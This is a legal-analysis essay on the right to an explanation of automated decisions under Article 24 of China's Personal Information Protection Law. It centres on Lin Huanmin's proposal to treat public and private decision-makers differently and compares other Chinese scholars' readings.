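# Lin Huanmin on the right to an explanation of automated decisions in China's Personal Information Protection Law

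## What Article 24 says about explaining automated decisions

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is the country's first statute devoted wholly to personal information. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Article 24 covers automated decision-making, which means using computer programs to assess a person from personal information and make a decision on that basis, such as whether the person gets a loan. People significantly affected by such a decision may ask for an explanation, but the article does not specify how much explanation they should get.

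Lin Huanmin (林洹民) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on the regulation of algorithms and artificial intelligence. The index entry for Lin's 2024 article on how China should legislate for AI, *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, lists Lin at the law school of the Central University of Finance and Economics. In that article, Lin favours flexible rights and duties because different values take priority in different uses of AI. In the article on the explanation right, Lin makes the narrower claim that public bodies and private companies should owe different explanations.

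### The three paragraphs

The Chinese original, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), appeared in the Standing Committee's gazette together with four documents from the drafting.

Paragraph 1 of Article 24 covers every automated decision that uses personal information, however trivial. It requires the "processor", the PIPL's term for whoever decides why and how to handle the information, to ensure that the decision-making is transparent and the results fair and impartial. Processors also must not impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade. This pricing rule was added to the third draft in August 2021, after legislators and members of the public asked for action against 大数据杀熟, the practice of using data about regular customers to charge them more.

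Paragraph 2 requires anyone who sends personalised feeds or marketing by automated means to also offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. A shopping app user, for example, can opt out without having to show any harm.

The right to an explanation comes from paragraph 3 of Article 24. Chinese scholars call it 算法解释权, the algorithmic explanation right, although the article does not use the word "algorithm". Individuals may request an explanation when a decision significantly affects their rights and interests. The request goes to the processor, not to whoever wrote the software. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program is still the processor as long as it decides the purpose and method of the scoring, and Article 59 requires a supplier that handles the data on the bank's behalf to help it meet its duties.

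The right to an explanation applies to decisions that the processor made by automated decision-making and that have a significant effect (重大影响). The wording doesn't require the effect to be bad, so someone who got a loan, but on poor terms, could also ask for an explanation.

Paragraph 3 lets a person ask for an explanation (说明) but does not specify what must be explained. Other articles are more definite. Article 48 covers the processor's rules for handling information, and Article 50 requires a processor that turns down a request to state its reasons (说明理由). Under paragraph 3, a bank that described its scoring system in general terms and a bank that accounted for one particular refusal could both claim to have complied. None of the four drafting documents discusses the paragraph.

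### Where "solely" belongs

Paragraph 3 also contains a right to refuse automated decisions, which is narrower than the right to an explanation. Both rights require an automated decision with a significant effect, but the refusal right covers only decisions that the processor makes solely by automated means. The character 仅, "solely", occurs once, in the refusal clause at the end of the paragraph, so it does not limit the explanation right. English versions keep the word in the same clause. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) uses "solely", and the translation by the compliance firm Prighter uses "only".

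Suppose a program scores a loan applicant, and a loan officer, after actually reviewing the file, follows the score and rejects the application. Because a human took part, the applicant cannot invoke the right to refuse solely automated decisions, but can still ask for an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

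The definition in Article 73 fits this reading. It describes automated decision-making as using a computer program to automatically analyze and assess a person's habits, interests, or economic, health or credit status, and then making a decision. It does not expressly exclude human involvement, and if it did, the word "solely" in paragraph 3 would be redundant. It is less clear how small the program's role can be. An official who glances at a score among a dozen other papers has perhaps not decided "by means of" it. Paragraph 3 also does not specify what happens after a person refuses a solely automated decision, for instance whether a human must then decide the case afresh.

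### The provisions around it

Article 44, the first in the PIPL's chapter on individual rights, gives people the right to know about and decide on the handling of their information, and to restrict or refuse it, unless other laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. China Justice Observer treats the right to an explanation as an extension of this right to know. On that view, an explanation is meant to tell people what others do with their data. This leaves open whether it must also give them enough information to contest the result.

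Article 48 lets individuals require a processor to explain its rules for handling personal information. It sets no threshold, so they can use it without showing that a decision significantly affected them. But these rules mainly cover things such as the purpose and method of handling, the kinds of information handled and how long the processor keeps it. They need not explain how a model uses the information to reach a decision.

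Article 50 sets out the procedure. Processors must provide a convenient way to receive and handle requests, and must give reasons when they refuse one. A person whose request is refused can sue. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed this right in a report dated 19 August 2021, the day before the vote. The right to sue matters a good deal for the right to an explanation, because without it a person who got no answer would depend on a regulator choosing to act.

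Article 55 requires a processor to carry out an impact assessment before using personal information for automated decisions. Under Article 56, the assessment must cover whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the processing affects individuals, what security risks it creates, and whether the safeguards match those risks. The processor must keep the report for at least three years. Much of the information needed for an explanation should therefore be on record before anyone asks for one. However, the PIPL gives individuals no express right to see the report, and Guodong Du, writing for China Justice Observer, lists the publication of these reports among the points that the law leaves unclear.

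### How the law reaches state organs

All of this would be simple if Article 24 concerned only companies. Article 33 applies the PIPL to state organs as well, subject to any special rules in the section that runs from Article 33 to Article 37. Those special rules are short:

- Article 34 confines state organs to the powers and procedures that laws and administrative regulations lay down, and to what their statutory duties require.
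- Article 35 makes them notify people, except where secrecy rules apply, no notice is necessary by law, or notice would impede their duties.
- Article 36 makes them store the information in China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.
- Article 37 extends the same regime to organisations that a law or regulation has authorised to manage public affairs.

None of the five mentions automated decisions. China also has no general statute on automated administration, so whether Article 24 binds state organs has to be inferred. Xixin Wang, who teaches constitutional and administrative law at Peking University, infers that it does in *China* (2026), a country chapter in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. Wang reasons that the general rules bind state organs unless a special rule displaces them, and no special rule covers automated decisions. Wang also writes that the PIPL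 leaves "automated decision-making" undefined. Article 73 does define it, but Wang is right that no national statute defines automated *administrative* decisions.

The inference looks sound. Wang Liming, in *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, a set of slides on the PIPL's main features, also describes the law as covering state organs, authorised public bodies, companies and individuals, unless the law provides otherwise. The absence of an exception in Article 24 also supports the inference, since Article 45 expressly applies Article 35's exceptions to the right to see and copy one's information. On the wording, then, an agency cannot refuse to explain a decision merely because explaining would interfere with its work. A court might still read an exception into Article 24 or find one in another statute.

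A company that seriously breaches the PIPL risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Article 66). If a state organ neglects its duties, a superior organ or the data protection authorities can order it to correct the fault, and the officials responsible face disciplinary action (Article 68). Xixin Wang knows of no case in which a citizen has sued the government over an automated administrative decision. The best-known case of public accountability happened outside the courts. The COVID-19 health-code system governed people's movements by colour, and in 2022 local authorities in Henan province used it to give red codes to people planning to protest over a banking fraud. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted.

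In *税权均衡*, a study of algorithms in tax collection, Yang Xiaoqiang and Wang Sen (2023) doubt that the right to an explanation can apply directly between a taxpayer and the tax authority, because the two are not equals. Their objection concerns how well the right would work there. It does not defeat the inference from Article 33, which makes no exception for unequal parties.

### Kinds of explanation

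Paragraph 3 does not name what the processor has to explain, so the argument over it is largely about what an explanation could be. A *system-level explanation* describes how a decision system works in general: its purpose, its inputs, and the main factors it takes into account. A *decision-level explanation* gives the reasons the system reached a particular result for a particular person. The refused applicant would learn from a system-level explanation that the bank's program considers income, existing debts and repayment history, and from a decision-level explanation that two missed payments last spring led to the refusal.

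Before a decision, the processor can explain only the system, since there is no result yet to account for. Afterwards it can explain either the system or the individual decision. Article 48 fits a system-level explanation, and a person can use it at any time. Paragraph 3 of Article 24 presupposes a decision, which suggests an explanation after the event. It also requires a person to show a significant effect, which would be odd if it gave them only the general description that Article 48 already offers everyone. This seems the best textual argument for a decision-level reading, but it is not conclusive, because an explanation of a decision system can go well beyond the information-handling rules covered by Article 48 and still leave out the individual case.

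In *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, an article on what explainability means in law, Huang Shih-chun of National Taiwan University instead distinguishes subject-centred from model-centred explanation. Subject-centred explanation tells people about others who received similar decisions. It concerns the person's situation but is not quite a decision-level explanation, because it need not identify what drove the person's own result. Model-centred explanation is close to a system-level explanation. It covers an outline of the training data, the type of model, its most important factors and how well it performs. Huang would leave out the weights of the factors and the source code.

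An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, an article on levels of algorithmic transparency, takes the distinction between built-in and after-the-fact transparency from computer science. A model has built-in transparency if it is simple enough for people to follow as it stands, while after-the-fact methods are used to explain models that are too complex for that. This distinction is separate from whether an explanation comes before or after a decision, because a bank could need after-the-fact methods even to describe its system before the first customer applies.

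### What the text leaves open

The right to an explanation applies only if the decision has a significant effect. The same phrase appears in Article 27, on information already public, and in Article 55, but neither article defines it. Article 55 lists automated decision-making among the activities that require an impact assessment and ends the list with "other" handling that has a significant effect, which suggests that every automated decision has one. That cannot be right for Article 24, because the threshold would then exclude nothing. A refused loan presumably meets the threshold and a single misjudged advertisement presumably does not, but a suspended seller's account or a courier's worse shifts could fall on either side.

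How detailed an explanation must be is just as unsettled. An finds Article 24 too general and abstract to answer the key questions. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, both on the staff of a Shanghai district court, complain in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024) that paragraph 3 is so vague that judges lack proper standards for reviewing explanations. They want courts to work out the missing rules themselves and adjust the degree of explanation to the setting. Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. When Liu Junchen of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission presented the first draft in October 2020, he told the Standing Committee that it left room for theoretical questions still in dispute, though he did not name this one. Regulators have since issued rules on recommendation algorithms, but Wang Menglu's *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (2024) still lists "inadequacies of the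 algorithmic transparency principle" among the regime's problems.

The PIPL does not mention trade secrets, though protecting them can limit how detailed an explanation is. A lender may fear that a full account of its model would reveal the design to competitors or help applicants game it. Huang accepts that opening up a model can infringe its maker's trade secrets, and adds that the result may be too complicated to mean much to the person affected, even where a fuller explanation is warranted, as with an automated decision by a public body. If so, protecting trade secrets conflicts less with giving useful explanations than it seems to, because the weights and code a company most wants to protect are also what an ordinary applicant can least use. This is less clear for an applicant who has a lawyer and an expert.

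Article 24 uses one word, "processor", for everyone who has to explain a decision, whether a tax office, a bank or a shopping app, and the section on state organs adds no separate standard. One could read this as a choice for a uniform rule, or equally argue that so bare a duty to explain has to mean different things for different processors. The question is still disputed. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作*, argues for different versions of the right in public, private and mixed settings, and for varying who holds it.

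## Lin's case for separating public and private decisions

The subtitle of Lin's article on the explanation right, *《个人信息保护法》中的算法解释权*, contains Lin's thesis, a strategy of separate rules for public and private settings. It doesn't include reasons for the division, so those below come from the PIPL and other Chinese scholars, and Lin may put the case differently.

In a 2024 article on AI legislation, Lin argues more generally that China need not build its AI law on risk management, because risks are hard to assess and classify and the approach can let harm happen. For research, Lin says the law should instead respect scientific autonomy, make ethics part of development and remove institutional barriers. For applications, it should address the ways AI distorts the activities it is used in, partly through broadly worded rights and duties, including new rights, that can be adapted to each setting.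 Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology) and delegated rule-making would let regulators adjust as they go.

The explanation right seems to be a right of this kind. But the reasoning supports more than two standards, because the values at stake also differ among decisions by insurers, lenders and music apps, which are mostly private. Separating public from private decisions requires a reason that applies much more strongly to public power than to anything else.

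### Why one standard might not do

Lin's argument starts from a gap in paragraph 3 of Article 24, which leaves open how much explanation is enough and does not require the answer to be the same for everyone.

Public and private decision-makers also get their power from different sources. A company often relies on consent or a contract to use personal information. For government data, Wang Mingmin (2024), in *自动化行政中的个人信息治理*, an article on personal information in automated administration, treats the legal basis as the agency's need to perform its statutory duties. So the person affected may never have agreed to deal with the agency and usually can't go to a different one, whereas a refused borrower can try another bank. This is a policy argument, and it is weak where there is only one lender.

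The more important difference is what each decision-maker has to justify. A bank may decline to lend for any reason the law does not forbid, while an agency may refuse a claim only on grounds the law provides. Zhang Qingbo (2025), a law professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, argues in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, an article on digital technology in government regulation, that agencies must show both how an algorithm establishes the facts and determines the legal consequences, and that its rules conform to legislation. Telling people which factors lowered their score explains a bank's refusal fairly well, but it does not fully explain an agency's, because they still don't know whether the law allowed the agency to count those factors.

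Companies also have interests to weigh against the applicant's. Yang Jianxun, who draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of the public sphere, prioritizes basic rights in public settings but balances efficiency against fairness in private ones.

One objection to Lin's case is that Article 24 does not distinguish between public and private decisions, and Xixin Wang reads it as binding agencies and companies alike. Han Siyang (2023) suggests a possible answer in *个人信息保护中的主观公权利*, an article on individuals' public-law rights over their information. Han describes the PIPL as cutting across several branches of law, and argues that the key to applying it is separating its private-law relationships from its public-law ones. On that view, the same duty can have different content in different relationships, much as a duty of care requires more of a surgeon than of a passer-by.

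This reply works only where the law's text does not settle a point, and the threshold of a significant effect applies to public and private decision-makers alike. Interpreting the law differently for the two is therefore easier to defend on how detailed an explanation must be than on when one is required.

### Who can ask, and what they get

Liu Jiaming (2024), a legal scholar at Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics, distinguishes companies from public bodies in *算法解释权适用的不同区分及其实践路径* by who may ask for an explanation, what kind of effect is enough, and what the explanation must contain. Against a company, only a specific person could ask, and only if the decision affected that person's "formal" rights and interests. Against a public body, people connected with the decision could ask too, and an effect on "substantive" interests would be enough. A company would owe only 事物性解释, roughly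 an account of what the algorithm is and does. A public body could also owe 事理性解释, an account of the reasoning behind it.

Liu Jiaming's test for private cases may be too narrow. If "formal" interests are legal entitlements, a refused loan applicant could not ask for an explanation, since nobody is entitled to a bank loan. Article 24 contains no such limit.

Yang Jianxun limits who can claim an explanation of a private decision in another way, by requiring a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker as well as a significant effect. Applying for a loan might create such a relationship, but someone a company scored without ever dealing with them would probably not qualify, even if the score did real damage. For public decisions, Yang would let anyone claim an explanation if the decision harms their basic rights, directly or indirectly. That could presumably include a child whose parent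 loses a benefit.

Zhang would lower the threshold for agencies. Article 44 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires an agency to tell people the facts, reasons and legal basis before it penalises them, and Article 38 of the Administrative Licensing Law requires reasons when it refuses a licence. Zhang infers that an agency must explain an algorithm behind any adverse decision, even one without a significant effect. A driver could then ask for an explanation of a small automated fine. The lower threshold avoids the difficulty with the wording of paragraph 3 because it comes from administrative law. Liu Jiaming and Yang Jianxun propose narrowing the right against companies, but the PIPL offers no comparable support for this.

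Zhang also goes into detail about what an agency should explain. Before an adverse automated decision, the system should send the person a document without waiting for a request. It would cover:

- the algorithm's purpose, technical principles and basis for deciding
- how it operates, with records of its operation
- the factors it considers and their weights
- how the algorithm connects to the decision in the individual case.

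The document should use plain language or visual aids so that an ordinary person can follow it. The person could then comment and ask for an official to review the case.

That combines a system-level and a decision-level explanation, and it includes the weights, which Huang would leave out. Most people would probably not understand much of it. Someone who has just lost a benefit needs the last item far more than the technical principles.

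### One score, two refusals

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a small loan and to a county office for a living allowance, and both use the same scoring program. Her brother recently sent several large deposits through her account to pay for their mother's operation, and the program gives her a low score because of them. The bank takes the score as a sign that she may not repay, the office takes it as a sign of undeclared income, and both turn her down.

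The plain wording of Article 24 gives her the same rights against both. The table shows how a divided reading could separate the two cases. Its entries are inferred from the positions above and from general Chinese law, and Lin might fill it in differently.

| | Bank loan | Living allowance | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she can ask | After a refusal with a significant effect | After any adverse decision | Zhang's reading of administrative statutes |
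| What she learns | The main factors, and which of her data counted against her | The facts the office found, the rule it applied, and how the deposits led to the refusal | Policy, supported by agencies' duties to give reasons |
| What the decision-maker may withhold | Weights and code | Details that would defeat checks for fraud, but not the grounds of the refusal | Policy |
| What a court can do | Order the bank to explain | Annul the refusal and require a new decision | Civil and administrative procedure |

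The bank would tell her that the deposits lowered her score. She could then show where the money came from and ask the bank to reconsider. The bank would not have to defend its practice of marking down irregular deposits, except to the extent that paragraph 1 of Article 24 requires fair results. Even if she won in court, she would probably get a better explanation rather than a loan.

The office has more to account for. If the legal test for the allowance is income, a low score is not a reason to refuse, and the office has to show that she had the income. Zhang argues that a machine-learning system can at most indicate what is likely, so officials must check whether evidence proves it in the particular case. An office that did this could explain its refusal by identifying the deposits and saying why it treated them as income, without explaining how the model works. If it could not do that,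 the refusal would be unsound, however well the office described the program.

The row on withholding has the weakest support, because paragraph 3 lists no grounds for withholding and a bank would have to rely on other laws to protect its trade secrets. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen would have courts examine whether an explanation's content is lawful and reasonable and where its limits lie, and would apply ordinary civil liability to the consequences. This approach fits a case against the bank better than one against the county office, because the person affected would challenge the office's decision through administrative review or an administrative lawsuit.

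### Whether agencies already owe reasons

If agencies already have to give reasons, Lin's separate category for public decisions may add little. The existing duties are fairly broad. Besides the laws on penalties and licences, Zhang cites Article 35 of the Administrative Compulsion Law, which requires agencies to give notice before using coercive measures. Zhang also notes that courts have extended duties of notice to patent re-examination and the registration of land-use rights. Some of these duties can protect a company that an agency fines, whereas Article 24 of the PIPL protects only individuals.

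The statutes on penalties and licences still leave gaps. They don't cover the refusal of a living allowance, for example, so Zhang's argument applies to it only through a general principle drawn from those statutes, unless the rules on social assistance themselves require reasons. Article 24 covers the refusal directly if the decision was automated and its effect was significant.

An agency can also give a reason that conceals the program's role. "Your income exceeds the limit" doesn't tell the woman that a program inferred her income from her brother's deposits. Zhang would treat the algorithm as part of the basis or the reasons for the decision, so that the existing duties cover it too. Not every agency will read those duties that way, and a right expressly about automated decisions makes it harder for agencies to leave the algorithm out of their explanations.

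Officials may also be unable to give reasons. Yang Xiaoqiang and Wang Sen describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used risk-assessment software and wrongly treated thousands of recipients as fraudsters. Only a few senior officials had access to the system, so ordinary staff could not tell people why it had picked them out. Zhang warns that in China, a system that decides instantly may leave no time for notice or a hearing, and officials may assume that it has already taken the required steps. A second duty would help only if it made agencies keep usable records and train staff before they deployed a system, since an agency that ignores one duty can ignore another.

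Lin's best reply is probably to accept the overlap and treat it as evidence for separating public and private decisions. Agencies already have duties to give facts, reasons and legal grounds for their decisions, and companies mostly do not. The word "explanation" in Article 24 can therefore mean more for agencies without any change to the text. On this view, the PIPL extends the existing duties to automated decisions that the older statutes do not clearly cover. But this would make the public half of Lin's case less distinctive, because agencies' duties to explain would come mostly from administrative law.

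### Tax offices, contractors and platforms

Tax administration is clearly public, but it complicates the idea that public bodies should explain more. Yang Xiaoqiang and Wang Sen mention a platform that the tax bureau and police in Xiamen built to catch people who issue false invoices or fraudulently claim tax refunds. Fully explaining how the platform selects suspects could help them avoid detection. Yang and Wang reject complete transparency, partly because of trade and state secrets, and propose "appropriate transparency", which means giving the taxpayer a clear written explanation that they can understand. They would also write the taxpayer's right to an explanation into the Tax Collection and Administration Law, so that it would not have to depend on the PIPL.

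One solution is to separate choosing whom to investigate from deciding what they owe. The tax office could keep its selection methods fairly secret, because an investigation still gives the taxpayer a chance to answer. Once it demands money, it should have to give the facts and the calculation behind the demand. But an investigation can be a burden too, and a taxpayer whom a biased program selects every year has good reason to ask why.

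According to Yang Xiaoqiang and Wang Sen, Chinese tax authorities outsource most of their algorithmic models. The agency, as the processor, still owes the explanation, but what the explanation must include is less clear if the contractor claims the design as a trade secret. If the law is read as setting separate standards for public and private decisions, the public standard should apply whenever an agency makes the decision, even if a contractor built the model. Otherwise an agency could reduce its duties by buying software instead of writing it.

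The agency would then need a contract that gives it access to whatever it has to explain. It would also need people who understand the system. Yang Xiaoqiang and Wang Sen suggest that tax authorities train specialists and develop models jointly with outside experts. Zhang would add regular audits by independent technical bodies, with published reports. Zhang worries that automation passes official discretion to engineers and developers, who choose the variables and interpret the legal rules in code. The agency therefore has to justify the contractor's choices as well.

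Platforms are the hardest case for dividing decisions into public and private. A delivery company is private, but a courier whose shifts are cut by its algorithm may lose more than someone denied a minor permit by an agency. Under Liu Jiaming's scheme, the courier would presumably get the less detailed explanation. Yang Jianxun puts platforms in a third category, where public and private law apply together. The private-sector rule determines who may ask for an explanation, so the courier must have a specific legal relationship with the platform and be significantly affected by the decision. Basic rights then help determine what the platform must explain, because they limit its private power, to a degree that can vary.

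This seems closer to what matters to the courier, but it undermines the original line between public and private decisions. If a platform owes more because people depend on it, so might the only bank in a county, and a small public library might owe less than either. The two categories then start to become a scale of power and dependence. Yang Jianxun's approach is also hard to apply, because Chinese courts do not rest civil judgments directly on the constitution. A judge would have to bring in basic rights by interpreting ordinary law, and Article 24 gives little guidance on how. Lin could keep the simpler line and treat platforms as private companies that owe unusually full explanations. That would be easier to apply, but Lin would have to concede that whether a decision is public or private does not by itself settle how full the explanation must be.

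## How other Chinese scholars read the right

Lin divides the right to an explanation according to who makes the decision. Other Chinese scholars mostly start from the right's purpose, such as personal autonomy, trust, informed consent or human dignity. The purpose they choose affects how much a processor has to explain. It also affects whether the distinction between public and private decision-makers matters, because a purpose that suits a bank's customers may not suit people who need a permit.

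### Commercial decisions first

Zhang Linghan's *商业自动化决策的算法解释权研究* appeared in 2018, three years before the PIPL, so it belongs to the earlier debate over whether China should have a right to explanation and does not interpret Article 24. As its title indicates, it concerns commercial automated decisions, whereas Article 24 applies to processors in general.

Limiting the right to commerce leaves out some cases much like commercial ones. Cai and Ji (2020), in *Legal Regulation of Algorithms From the Perspective of Interpretability*, mention programs that analyse students' campus-card spending and family circumstances to give poor students discreet financial help. A student whom the program overlooks needs an explanation about as much as a refused borrower does, but is left out because the university isn't selling anything.

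Zhang Linghan later turned to decisions by public agencies, using a different body of law. Her 2020 article in the journal 东方法学 is about the conflict between automated decisions and administrative due process, the procedural safeguards that agencies owe the people affected by their decisions. Tang Anran (2025), a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cites it on how algorithms create unequal access to information and shorten the administrative process. The article seems to add to Zhang's 2018 position rather than reverse it. Zhang's 2019 article on algorithmic power bears on whether transparency is technically possible. An cites it as an example of early doubts about opening the "black box" of machine learning, and argues that newer methods have largely answered those doubts.

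Due process may not be enough for public decisions either. Tang argues that an agency using a machine-learning system is doing something like making rules as well as deciding individual cases, so courts also need to review whether the system's general rules are lawful. If a county's program counted every transfer between relatives as income, for example, the rule would be wrong even if the county explained it clearly to each applicant it turned down.

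Zhang Xin gave the right a broader basis in a 2019 article, *演算法解釋權與演算法治理路徑研究*. Zhang argues that the right respects people's autonomy, supports "technological due process", and stops those who run algorithms from making others bear the harm. These reasons can apply to both companies and agencies. Zhang would vary the explanation by field of use and by how deeply the algorithm is embedded in society. A credit score used by nearly every lender would presumably count as deeply embedded, even though each lender is private.

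Since the PIPL took effect, much of the writing has still dealt with one setting at a time. Ben Zhaoqing (2024), in *算法解释权*, works out who can claim the right, when, and for what content, in the context of commercial decisions. *商业算法自动化决策的私权构建与实现* (2024) also deals with business algorithms, and treats the right as part of an open-ended bundle that includes rights to know about and refuse automated decisions. Chen Jinglin (2025), in *司法自动化决策的纾困原理与算法解释权路径展开*, applies the right to courts' own automated decisions and wants it to provide remedies before, during and after them. Because these works address different settings, they can describe different rights without contradicting each other.

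### Trust between the parties

Ding Xiaodong's article *基于信任的自动化决策*, published in 2022 in 中国法学, a leading Chinese law journal, rethinks the principle behind the explanation right and bases the right on trust. This matters because a person can receive a lot of information without having any more reason to trust the sender. If the aim is trust, the explanation needs to help the person judge how the processor is treating them.

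Ding also appears to see rights of this kind as more procedural than substantive. Huang Weiwen, a legal scholar at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics, cites the article for that point in *算法信任的法律性质*, a 2025 study of algorithmic trust. A procedural right would require a bank to take a refused applicant's request seriously, answer in terms the applicant can use, and perhaps consider the applicant's reply. Because it wouldn't require every explanation to contain the same things, it is harder to say when a bank has explained too little.

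Kim and Routledge make a similar argument in English in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, where they defend the right on the basis of trust and informed consent. They reject the view that consent is a single, completed transaction, especially when companies put data to secondary uses. On their view, a bank could still owe a customer who agreed to its data policy two years ago an account of what it has done with the data since. Ding need not rely on consent as they do, but a right based on a continuing relationship would also extend past the moment the customer signed.

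Ding's wider work does not favour a uniform rule. *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* (Ding 2022) treats algorithms as ways for people and machines to make decisions together, and denies that they are value-neutral. It lists disclosure, individual data rights and anti-discrimination rules as the traditional legal tools, and warns against using them mechanically. Lin could accept all of this. It remains open whether trust gives any reason to make the distinction between agencies and companies the main one.

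### Huang's objection

Huang Weiwen asks what the law protects when it protects trust in algorithms, and rejects three common answers. The first is that it protects a feeling of trust. Huang objects that the law governs how people behave towards one another, and that a company can produce the feeling by deceiving users or deleting unfavourable information, which the law ought to condemn.

The second answer is that the law protects the reliability of the algorithm itself. Huang replies that a good record is not enough, since people still distrust self-driving cars even where they are much safer than human drivers. Results also don't show whether the algorithm serves a proper aim.

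On the third answer, people can trust an algorithm if they can trust the rules that govern it, such as rights to transparency and explanation. Huang agrees that good rules support trust, but denies that trust consists of them. Rights and accountability may be necessary for trust without being part of it, just as sunlight is necessary for life but, unlike proteins, is not part of a living thing. The distinction matters in practice because the law can adapt rules to the setting if they are only necessary conditions for trust, whereas anything that is part of trust has to be present every time.

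In Huang's own account, trust is a relationship in which a user entrusts a task to an algorithm's provider. The user must have good reason to believe that the algorithm can do the task and will do it for the user's purpose, and the provider must respond reasonably on both points. Huang calls the three parts ability, intention and cognition, where cognition is the user's knowledge of the other two.

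The objection mostly does not apply to Ding's argument. Huang cites Ding while discussing the third answer, but only on the procedural character of the rules, and does not reconstruct or rebut Ding's argument. Someone who bases the explanation right on trust between the parties can say that explanations help to produce trust without saying that trust *is* confidence in the rules. Huang describes rights and accountability in much the same way, as intermediate tools. The objection would succeed only if Ding thought that a properly followed procedure was enough, even when the person learned nothing from it about what the system could do or whose purposes it served.

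Huang's model also fits Article 24 rather badly. Unlike a driver who entrusts a task to a navigation app, a loan applicant entrusts nothing to the bank's scoring program. The bank uses the program for its own purposes, and may use it to turn the applicant away. The applicant might still trust the bank to treat applications honestly, which is closer to the trust between parties that Ding has in mind.

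One part of Huang's argument does count against trust as a general basis for the right. Huang holds that there is no trust without choice, and that people who drink tap water or go to hospital may be relying on these services without trusting them. The same seems true of someone who needs a living allowance and can apply to only one county office. If so, trust is a poor explanation of why the office owes reasons. Ding could answer that explanations matter even more when people cannot leave. This is plausible, but it is an argument about power rather than trust. It would support Lin's distinction between public and private, except where a dominant platform leaves people with just as little choice.

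### Consent and technical detail

Lü Bingbin derives a duty to explain algorithms from informed consent in *論個人信息處理者的算法說明義務*, published in July 2021, a month before the legislature adopted the PIPL. People can consent properly only if the processor tells them enough, in explicit terms, and this includes explaining any algorithm it uses to make decisions. Lü also gives other reasons for the duty and some against it, and sets its limits by weighing them. The processor must give useful information about the technology and how it uses the technology, but need not give technical details or complex mathematics. Lü proposes a system of algorithmic accountability to make up for what the explanation leaves out.

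This works fairly well for a shopping app that asks permission to build a profile, but less well for paragraph 3 of Article 24. Consent comes before the processing, while the paragraph concerns a decision that has already affected someone. An applicant can understand in general how a bank scores people, agree to it, and still not know why the bank rejected them. The purpose of consent therefore points towards a system-level explanation. One can extend it to individual decisions, as Kim and Routledge's idea of continuing consent suggests, but this needs a separate argument.

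Consent is an even weaker basis for explaining public decisions, since agencies often act without it. *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, a 2023 article on the legitimacy of automated administration, adds that most people cannot fully understand the logic of an automated decision or its possible consequences, so agreeing to it is not real self-determination. That criticism also applies to many private contracts. Lü's duty is partly a response to it, but a short explanation may not solve the problem.

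The exclusion of technical detail is easier to defend, because it still leaves room for useful explanations. An describes a method called counterfactual explanation, in which someone changes the data slightly and checks whether the result changes too. The bank could rerun the application of the woman whose brother sent money through her account, this time without his deposits. If the program then approved it, the bank could tell her that the deposits had made the difference. She would have a decision-level explanation with no mathematics in it. One weakness of the method is that several different changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the bank could pick the one that embarrassed it least.

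Huang proposes a combination similar to Lü's. Providers should first give users a simple way to see direct evidence that an algorithm is trustworthy. When users can't check the evidence themselves, or checking would be too burdensome, providers should open the system to experts, audits and public supervision. Accountability of this kind can supplement individual explanations but not replace them. An audit can show that a scoring program is generally sound, but an applicant can't learn from it that the bank misread a deposit.

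### Dignity as a reason for one standard

An gives the most direct reason to doubt that it should matter whether the decision-maker is public or private. Many scholars value transparency because it helps prove wrongdoing or improve a system. An argues that it also has value in itself, because people need to understand the systems that judge them to develop freely and keep their dignity. A borrower who never learns how a bank's program assesses people cannot adjust to it beforehand or learn from a refusal. An compares such people to the heroine of the film *The Story of Qiu Ju*, a villager who keeps seeking an explanation for a wrong done to her family.

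These reasons apply to a bank as much as to a tax office, so An uses one term, "algorithm controllers", for both large companies and public institutions. An also gives an example of transparency changing a company's behavior without court action. After media reports that the food-delivery platform Meituan was squeezing its couriers with delivery-time estimates, Meituan disclosed and improved the algorithm to protect its image, although legal liability would have been hard to establish. The example supports public disclosure better than an individual right, because the pressure came from readers, not from a courier's request.

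An argues that transparency rules protecting dignity and freedom should be binding law, but that where rules depend on explanation technology, controllers could decide what to disclose after following a strict legal procedure. The right to an explanation seems to belong in the second group. This gives controllers a good deal of discretion, which is hard to reconcile with an individual right to an explanation.

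### What a court would check

A court has to decide whether a particular explanation was good enough, and none of these justifications answers that by itself. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, the Shanghai court staff who complain about the vagueness of paragraph 3, propose a test with four elements:

- **Precondition:** whether the decision had a significant effect, which the court would judge differently at different stages.
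- **Content:** whether the explanation is lawful and reasonable, and where its limits lie.
- **Standard:** how full the explanation must be in that setting.
- **Liability:** what follows under traditional civil law if the processor falls short.

The order is useful. If a bank refused a loan because of a low score, the court would first ask how much the refusal mattered to the applicant, then consider what the bank told her. It could therefore require more detail for a mortgage than for a small purchase on credit. The test works without Lin's two categories, though a judge could treat the exercise of public power as one feature of the setting.

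The last element is the least promising because civil liability usually depends on harm, and an applicant may struggle to show what she lost by not getting an explanation if the bank was entitled to refuse her anyway. An order to explain would help her more than damages would. It is also easier to justify if the right protects dignity or trust, since neither depends on proving a financial loss.

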